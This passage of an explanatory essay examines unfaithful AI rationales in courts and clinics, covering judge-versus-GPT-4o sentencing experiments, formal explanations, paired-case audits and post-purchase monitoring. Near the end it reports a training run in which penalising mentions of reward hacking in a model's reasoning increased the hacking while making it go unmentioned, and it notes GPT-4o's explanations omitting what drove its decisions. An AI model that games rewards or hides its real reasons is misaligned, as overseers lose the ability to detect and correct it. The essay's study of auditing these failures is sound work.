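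This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a program could achieve it while ignoring the facts of the case. Suppose five judges impose sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. The average is 8 years, and the judges' sentences differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A program that always answers "10 years" would be two years away, so it would count as more accurate than the judges. The models' sentences also varied less than the judges', which helps defendants who want the same treatment as others but doesn't show that the sentences were right.

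The argument from accuracy works better for factual questions that arise in court. *From understanding to justifying* applies the idea of reliability to AI that evaluates forensic evidence. Researchers can test such software on samples whose source they already know. A bail decision also depends partly on a factual question, whether the defendant will return to court, but in most US states the judge has to consider other things too. Posner and Saran observe that the law rarely makes an important dispute depend on one measurable quantity.

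Reasons also have a different role in court than in medicine. A patient whose treatment works has what she came for, even if nobody can explain why it worked. But a court that convicts a defendant also owes him an explanation, partly so that he can challenge the decision, and many legal systems require courts to give one. A correct ruling fails to meet this duty if its reasons are missing or false, but the failure is harder to notice when they are false because the court appears to have explained its decision.

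### Do people explain themselves any better?

All of this assumes that human reasons are worth having. In a 1977 article, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often misreport the causes of their own judgements. In one experiment, 52 shoppers said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings they thought was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked directly.

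Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often work out a likely reason for their behaviour instead of observing the real one. In some of their experiments, outsiders who only heard about the situation guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. Such reasons are plausible but unfaithful, as a language model's can be. The stockings experiment is an extreme case because the shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair, whereas a doctor choosing between diagnoses usually has some real evidence. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people's reports are sometimes correct, particularly when the real cause is obvious.

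Judges routinely deny that sympathy affects their rulings. Elena Kagan told senators considering her nomination to the US Supreme Court that "it's law all the way down", according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Spamann and Klöhn (2016) tested this claim in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* by giving US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a version of Perišić's appeal.

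The researchers replaced Perišić with one of two fictional defendants. Ante Horvat deeply regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, while Borislav Vuković mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. These differences were not supposed to matter legally, though Posner and Saran note that a judge could arguably treat remorse as a clue to the defendant's intent. Each judge also received one of two real precedents, one that supported upholding the conviction and one that supported reversing it.

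The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations but did not mention the defendants' characteristics.

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. They ran the model 25 times on each of the four versions of the case and compared its decisions with those of 31 judges and 91 law students. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. Some of the figures are calculated from the published differences between groups.

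| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Sympathetic | Reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o and the students followed the precedent more than the judges did, and neither was clearly affected by how sympathetic the defendant was. Oddly, nearly all of the gap in how the judges treated the two defendants arose when the precedent supported conviction, and they were harsher to the sympathetic defendant when the precedent favoured him. With only about eight judges for each version of the case, chance could easily have produced part of this pattern.

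Later experiments also make the effect of sympathy less certain. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions, and weak evidence at best that the law did. In *Judges in the Lab* (2021), Spamann and colleagues tested 299 judges from seven countries on an international criminal appeal. The effect of precedent was barely detectable, and they estimated it to be smaller than that of legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. But a review by Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, concludes that judges do rule more favourably for sympathetic litigants. The three experiments more consistently found that the law had little measurable influence on decisions that judges are supposed to base on it.

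### What GPT-4o cited and what moved it

GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges and 63% for the students. It cited the tribunal's statute in 76%, compared with 34% for the judges. Part of the difference is due to length, since the judges averaged 93 words and GPT-4o averaged 145.

Citing precedent more often does not make an explanation more faithful. Precedent influenced GPT-4o's decisions, but the model still upheld 76% of convictions when precedent supported reversal, compared with 98% when precedent supported upholding them. When Posner and Saran told it to take sympathy into account, precedent no longer clearly affected its decisions, yet 89% of its explanations still mentioned precedent.

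GPT-4o's reasons could also change while its decision stayed the same. Posner and Saran gave it a case with a sympathetic defendant and precedent supporting conviction, then told it to follow different legal philosophies, including legal realism, which here meant letting moral and practical concerns affect the result. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time. When told to follow legal realism, it added moral and practical arguments for the decision it had reached on precedent alone.

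In another test, GPT-4o acted as a legal scholar assessing the trial court's decision. This time the defendant did affect its answers, but it agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, whereas the judges tended to do the opposite. Like the judges, it never mentioned sympathy in its explanations.

Some newer models, including Llama 4 Scout and, at one setting, GPT-4.1, were also affected by the defendant when they acted as judges. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the subtle signs of sympathy because it could read only summaries of the longest documents. That is hard to reconcile with their description of the experiment, in which those signs appeared only in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, both of which GPT-4o received in full.

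Posner and Saran doubt that GPT-4o was the better judge, because it decided cases much as students did, and few people would prefer students to experienced judges. They also consider an AI trained to imitate judges perfectly. It would let factors outside the law affect its decisions and then write explanations based only on the law. They find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting such a judge, although the experiments suggest that some human judges already work this way.

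### Is it a double standard?

In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues asked whether critics hold algorithms to a standard that people do not meet. According to Durán and Jongsma, they reject the assumptions that medical AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers and that people can effectively inspect human decisions. Hatherley and colleagues add that human explanations can also be biased and encourage overconfidence, yet doctors rely on them all the time.

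One reply is that people can be questioned about their reasons. A colleague can ask a doctor why she ruled out a blood clot, and her answer may reveal a test she forgot to order. Questioning is good at exposing weak justifications, but the shoppers' denials show that it may not uncover the real cause of a decision. Causes are easier to test for in software. Posner and Saran could change the defendant and rerun GPT-4o on the same case. Nobody can make a judge forget a case and decide it again, so Spamann and Klöhn could show that sympathy affected judges as a group but not which judges it had affected.

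People are also held to the reasons they give. When a judge relies on a precedent, lawyers will quote that ruling to her in later cases, and an appeal court may reverse her if she departs from it without explanation. Her stated reason can therefore constrain her later decisions even if it did not produce the first one. A language model's explanation does not constrain it in this way, because the model may weigh the same precedent differently in its next case. A clinician or judge who uses a decision aid is still responsible for the result, but one who adopts the aid's rationale also vouches for an account of the software that they usually cannot check.

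The remaining reply is that an error is harder to notice when every court makes it. Suppose each of 100 courts has a 10% chance of adopting a mistaken habit that spoils 50 cases a year. If the courts decide independently, about ten will adopt it, spoiling about 500 cases a year. If they all use the same aid, there is a 10% chance that every court adopts it, spoiling 5,000 cases, and a 90% chance that none does. The average is 500 either way. But lawyers and appeal judges can see the disagreement when only ten courts adopt the habit, and can ask what caused it. If all 100 adopt it, their agreement looks like a sign that they are right.

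People can share errors too, as surgeons did with radical mastectomy. A shared error in software may be easier to correct than one shared by people, since one update can fix it everywhere. But someone has to notice the error first, which is less likely when the software gives every court the same convincing but false rationale.

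## What can reveal a false rationale or limit its harm?

The surest way to avoid a false rationale is to use a model whose calculation is simple enough to serve as the rationale. A bail score that adds two points for each missed court date and one for a pending charge can show that sum, so it needs no separate explanation that might be wrong. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) urges developers to build such models for healthcare and criminal justice instead of trying to explain opaque ones. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most developers never try to build a readable model, and expresses doubt that any high-stakes decision needs an opaque one.

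The readable pneumonia model supports this view, since it was about as accurate as the neural networks. But its 46 factors were already in the patients' records. X-rays and legal files don't list the factors, so a person or a network has to extract them first, and a network may use a shortcut of its own to do so.

A readable formula is faithful, but it may still rely on a bad cue, as the asthma rule did. Readers may also fail to act on what they see. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites two studies in which people made no better decisions with readable models than with explanations added afterwards. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge saw a score from a simple, published formula, but decisions did not clearly improve.

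### Proving which findings are enough

A formal explanation offers a similar guarantee for models that are harder to read. It is a set of the patient's findings that determines the model's output whatever the other findings are, and every finding in the set is needed.

Suppose software diagnoses pneumonia whenever a patient has at least two of fever, cough and low blood oxygen. If a patient has all three, the diagnosis has three formal explanations, each a different pair of findings. Removing one finding at a time would make all three findings look unnecessary, because the diagnosis would stay the same, but the formal explanations show that any two are enough.

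Sonna and Grastien (2026) used this method in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* to look for correct diagnoses reached in unexpected ways. They searched public datasets for combinations of findings that always came with a positive diagnosis, and treated each combination as a rule a clinician might use. For each patient with those findings, a program set them aside and checked whether the patient's other findings still guaranteed the model's diagnosis. If they did, the diagnosis did not depend on the rule.

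The three small models tested gave the expected diagnosis for every patient who fitted a rule, so their accuracy score for these patients would have been perfect in both datasets. In the breast tumour data, however, even the best model needed the rule in only about 14% of the 180 cases. In the heart disease data, the models needed it in roughly 86% to 94% of the 37 cases.

The breast tumour results probably contain a labelling mistake. The rule labels tumours positive if they have a smooth outline and low texture, which are typical of benign tumours, and the 357 "positive" cases match the number of benign tumours in this well-known dataset. If the labels are reversed, the figures still describe what the models depended on, but the rule meant to detect cancer actually excludes it. A formal guarantee covers the model's calculation and can't correct a mistake in the data or in the rule used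 for comparison.

The test was also strict, because a model failed if any sufficient set of findings left out part of the rule, even if another set included all of it. Sonna and Grastien therefore propose a looser standard, which requires only that at least one such set contain the whole rule. This would accept a model with several good reasons for a diagnosis, but also one with a good reason and a bad one.

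The method can reveal surprising cues. In data on 1,242 technology workers, two of the models predicted who had sought mental health treatment, and the feature that mattered most often was US citizenship. But these models used only ten yes-or-no features. Thirteen such features, as in the heart data, allow 8,192 combinations, and 30 allow more than a billion. Software can often avoid checking every combination, but a chest X-ray has far more than 30 pixels. A proof that certain pixels were sufficient for the model's prediction would also mean little to a radiologist.

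### Testing an aid before buying it

A hospital that can't read or formally analyse a model can still test it on new patients. The review *Rewiring the brain* describes SCORE-AI, which interprets recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Its developers trained it on 30,493 recordings and tested it on three independent datasets. In the test set from several centres, its specificity was 90%, compared with 73.3% for the consensus of three experts, so it gave fewer false alarms. Its sensitivity was 86.7%, compared with the experts' 93.3%, so it missed slightly more true cases. These figures are more useful to a buyer than the near-perfect scores the review reports for a different model on two standard datasets.

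Testing at a new site exposes a shortcut only if the cue stops working there, as the chest drain example showed. Such testing also doesn't assess the rationale, because the score depends only on the answers.

Hospitals could have doctors grade the rationales against a checklist. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* argues that this can't establish whether a rationale is faithful, because a checklist verifies the rationale's content, not why the model produced it. Testing faithfulness requires changing the case and observing how the model's output changes.

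Checklists can even make answers look more accurate than they are. The review describes a benchmark of expert writing tasks in nine fields, including medicine. Models covered more than two-thirds of the checklist items on average, but covering more items was only weakly related to being accurate, and the best model's overall score was only 33.4 out of 100.

The alternative is paired cases that differ in one respect. The review's example is MamaBench, a set of 217 pairs of short case descriptions in maternal and child health. In each pair, changing one clinical detail changes the correct diagnosis, and a typical failure was for a model to keep the original diagnosis. These pairs test whether a model responds to a detail that matters, but to find a shortcut, a hospital also needs pairs that differ only in a detail that should not matter.

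### A paired-case audit with 40 patients

Suppose a hospital is considering a language model that recommends which pneumonia patients to admit. The model usually cites low blood oxygen as its reason, but staff suspect that it responds to the name of the referring clinic, because one clinic sends unusually sick patients. The hospital could test this as follows.

1. Choose 40 past patients from that clinic whom the model correctly recommends admitting, citing low oxygen each time.
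2. Make two copies of each record. In one, change only the oxygen level to normal. In the other, change only the clinic's name.
3. Ask a clinician who hasn't seen the model's answers to check that each copy makes medical sense and to record whether the patient still needs admission.
4. Run the original record twice and each copy once, with the same settings, and keep the rationales.
5. Count how often each change alters the recommendation, and compare this with how often the two runs of the original differ.

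| Changing the oxygen level | Changing the clinic's name | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Alters the answer | Does not | The stated reason matters and the suspected cue does not. |
| Does not | Alters the answer | The rationale names the wrong cause. |
| Alters the answer | Alters the answer | The rationale is incomplete. |
| Does not | Does not | Either one may be enough, or something else decided the answer. |

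In the last situation, the hospital should change both details together. If the answer then changes, either detail alone was enough to produce the original answer. The clinician's judgement matters too, because a patient with normal oxygen may still need admission for other reasons, in which case the model's answer should stay the same.

Forty patients are enough to detect a common problem but can miss a rare one. If the clinic's name alters 12 of the 40 recommendations and repeated runs alter two, the name almost certainly has an effect, although the estimate of 30% is rough (95% confidence interval 18% to 45%). A cue that decides 5% of cases would leave all 40 recommendations unchanged about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰), and one that decides 2% would do so about 45% of the time.

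Editing a case to create a pair can produce an impossible patient. Mayne and colleagues found that one earlier method had created medically inconsistent breast cancer cases, so they instead used pairs of real cases that differed in no more than two recorded features. They allowed two because changing one at a time can miss features that work in combination. A hospital with a large archive could do the same, though patients whose records differ in only one feature may also differ in something nobody recorded.

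A court could run the same audit on a bail aid by making two copies of each file, changing only the defendant's postcode in one and only the number of missed court dates in the other. For drafting software, it could replace the governing statute with one that requires the opposite result, as in the authority-swap tests described earlier. The audit should cover more than characteristics such as race and sex. When Mayne and colleagues had models predict people's incomes, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to be highly misleading if the second case differed in education, while differences in sex, race or age had little effect.

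The audit's main weakness is that someone has to suspect the right cue. It would have found the asthma rule only if a doctor had thought to change the patient's history of asthma. Some cues are also hard to change alone, such as a slight difference in contrast across an X-ray. A model that passes could still give an unfaithful rationale for the next patient. The review of clinical rubrics points out that a changed answer does not alone prove that the original explanation was faithful. In this example, a low oxygen reading might have led an earlier doctor to write "urgent" in the notes. If the edited copy changed the reading and also removed that word, the model might have changed its answer because of the word.

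The buyer also needs permission to run altered records through the software, so it should ask for this before signing the contract.

### Training a model on reasons

Developers can use similar knowledge earlier, by training a model to ignore features that experts have marked as irrelevant. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

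error in the answers + λ₁ × reliance on marked features + λ₂ × size of the model's weights.

The last term is a standard way to discourage overfitting. Reliance is measured as how much the model's output would change if a marked feature changed very slightly, squared and summed over all the marked features. λ₁ sets how heavily this sum counts.

They tested the method on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. The same type of network scored 96% on digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, the test score rose to about 96%.

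Experts may not need to mark every case. In a simpler test with coloured images, marking about 5% of the training examples was enough to make the network switch to a different rule. Fifty examples, or 0.2%, were enough if the network saw marked examples at every training step.

Ross and colleagues also tried a version for developers who don't know which features are irrelevant. They trained one model, found the features it relied on most, and trained another with a penalty for using them. Repeating this produces several models that may be similarly accurate for different reasons, and an expert can choose among them. With the digits, one extra round restored the normal score, but by the last round the network had started using the squares again in some cases.

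These experiments used small networks and artificial shortcuts. A radiologist could mark a chest drain on an X-ray, but not a difference in contrast that affects the whole picture. The penalty also measures only the effect of very small changes to the input. That effect can be close to zero when the model is confident, even if a larger change would alter the answer. A developer can't choose λ₁ by checking accuracy on held-back cases from the same source, because the shortcut works there too. The adversarial training used on European human rights judgments similarly removes only the distractors that someone has listed.

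A model penalised for its written rationale can change what it writes without changing what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to results quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but solutions with signs of hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

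If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen the hacks it mentioned fall from about 89 to about 80, and would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. It was a small run, however, and not part of any product.

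A well-meaning medical developer could make the same mistake. Suppose doctors rate a model's rationales and mark down any that mention the referring clinic. Training on those ratings might teach the model to ignore the clinic, or only to stop mentioning it. The hospital would need paired cases to tell which had happened. Ross and colleagues' penalty is safer in this respect because it applies to the model's sensitivity to the feature. They confirmed the effect by changing the feature in the test images.

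### Changing what the user sees

Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, whether an explanation helps the user verify the answer matters much more than whether it is faithful. They give the example of software that decides whether there is a path through a maze. A user who is told only "yes" has to trust the software or solve the maze. If the software also draws the path, the user can quickly check that the line never crosses a wall, however the software reached its answer.

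Researchers compared 29 results from experiments on AI advice, looking for cases where people working with AI did better than either alone.

| Could the explanation verify the answer? | Results | People with AI beat both |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people also beat both when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld may have known the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. None of the five successes came from a clinic or court. They involved trivia, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes and multiple-choice questions. The failures included sepsis treatment, pretrial detention and predictions of reoffending.

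Verification can make even a poor aid useful. If the aid is right in a share *a* of cases, the user is right in a share *h* when working alone, and the user can always tell whether the aid is right, their combined accuracy is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*.

Fok and Weld give the example of an aid that is right only 10% of the time, which would raise the accuracy of someone who is right 80% of the time to 82%. At the imaginary Hospital B, where the aid was right in 60% of cases, a clinician with the same skill could reach 92%. This assumes that the clinician is as accurate on the cases the aid gets wrong as on the others, and that checking never fails.

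Many medical and legal questions don't allow such checks. Nobody can verify today that a defendant will commit a crime next year, for example. Other claims can be checked. A radiologist can look at a fracture that software has outlined, and a judge can open a cited case to see if it contains the quoted words. But a failed check may not prove that the conclusion is wrong. A path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit, and an invented precedent doesn't prove that the party who cited it should lose.

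Fok and Weld also consider advice that is right for the wrong reason. A user who notices the bad reason may wrongly reject the correct answer. A more careful user will work out the answer independently, so the aid saves no time. An explanation that the user can verify avoids both problems in the present case, even if it is unfaithful. But Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can do. A doctor who correctly verifies the software's finding of a shadow on one patient's lung may still trust the software too much with the next patient.

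Software can also make users think before they accept advice, an approach researchers call cognitive forcing. It might ask for the user's own answer first, or present evidence for and against several diagnoses without recommending one. Fok and Weld warn that these designs take more time and effort and can leave users less satisfied.

The dermatology experiment described earlier supports asking people for their own opinion before showing them the AI's advice, because physicians resisted the advice less when they saw it first. But practice alone may not protect people for long. In one of the tissue-sample experiments, people who had classified samples accurately on their own still adopted the biased AI's mistake once they had its advice.

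Recording the clinician's first answer also lets the hospital compare how often advice turned a right answer into a wrong one with how often it did the opposite. The hospital can't tell this from the final answer alone, because a clinician who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it.

The simplest option is to show no rationale. The primary care physicians in the dermatology study did best without one, although the difference was not statistically significant. Hiding the rationale removes the false account, but the hidden cue can still influence the advice. It also removes any faithful rationale that might have exposed the cue. In court, hiding the rationale would leave the judge to write the reasons, which may be an advantage, but the losing party might never learn that software had influenced the result.

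### Watching the aid after purchase

A cue that works when a hospital buys an aid may stop working later. Suppose an aid detects 95% of collapsed lungs in patients with a chest drain and 60% in patients without one. If 80% of patients with collapsed lungs have drains, it detects 88% overall. If the hospital then starts using it in the emergency department, where only 20% of them have drains, it detects 67%, even though the software hasn't changed.

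A hospital that records how many patients have drains could anticipate this before anyone counts the missed diagnoses. Recording scanners, wards and referral patterns could help in the same way. As with the paired audit, however, staff have to know which cue to record.

Checking accuracy directly doesn't require anyone to know the cue, but it can be slow. Suppose a specialist reviews 100 random cases a month without seeing the aid's advice. If the aid is right 95% of the time, the specialist should find about five errors. An alarm set at ten or more errors would go off in about 3% of normal months. If accuracy fell to 90%, the alarm would go off in about 55% of months, so the hospital would have roughly an 80% chance of noticing within two months. Smaller declines, or declines confined to a small group of patients, would take longer to detect.

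The specialist should not see the advice because it may have contaminated the hospital's records. If clinicians accept the aid's diagnosis and enter it in the record, the aid will appear nearly always right when checked against that record. Courts face the further difficulty that nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

None of this monitors the rationale. The hospital could do so by rerunning its 40 paired records after every software update. Since the records stay the same, a clear change in the results would suggest that the software's behavior had changed. The hospital should not share the records with the developer, who might train the next version on them.

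### Which safeguards address the rationale?

Readable models, formal explanations and paired-case audits directly address unfaithful rationales. Most of the other measures reduce wrong answers or help people catch them, and one of them can make rationales less faithful.

| Safeguard | Effect on unfaithful rationales | Effect on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model | Prevents them if the displayed rationale is the calculation | Helps only if someone notices and corrects a bad cue |
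| Formal explanation | Proves which findings were enough, so far for small models | Helps only if someone acts on what it reveals |
| Testing at new sites | None | Reveals errors where the cue stops working |
| Paired-case audit | Can expose them if staff suspect the right cue | Can show in advance where the aid will fail |
| Penalty for relying on marked features | None directly, though it may remove the cue a rationale hides | Reduces errors caused by those features |
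| Penalty on written reasoning | Can make them more common | Unreliable, because the behaviour may continue unmentioned |
| Evidence the user can check | Makes them matter less for that case, without revealing them | Helps users catch errors where checking is possible |
| User's judgement first | None | May stop users from following wrong advice |
| No rationale | Removes the false account but not the hidden cue | Mixed |
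| Monitoring accuracy and cues | None, unless it repeats the paired audit | Reveals a decline, sometimes after a delay |
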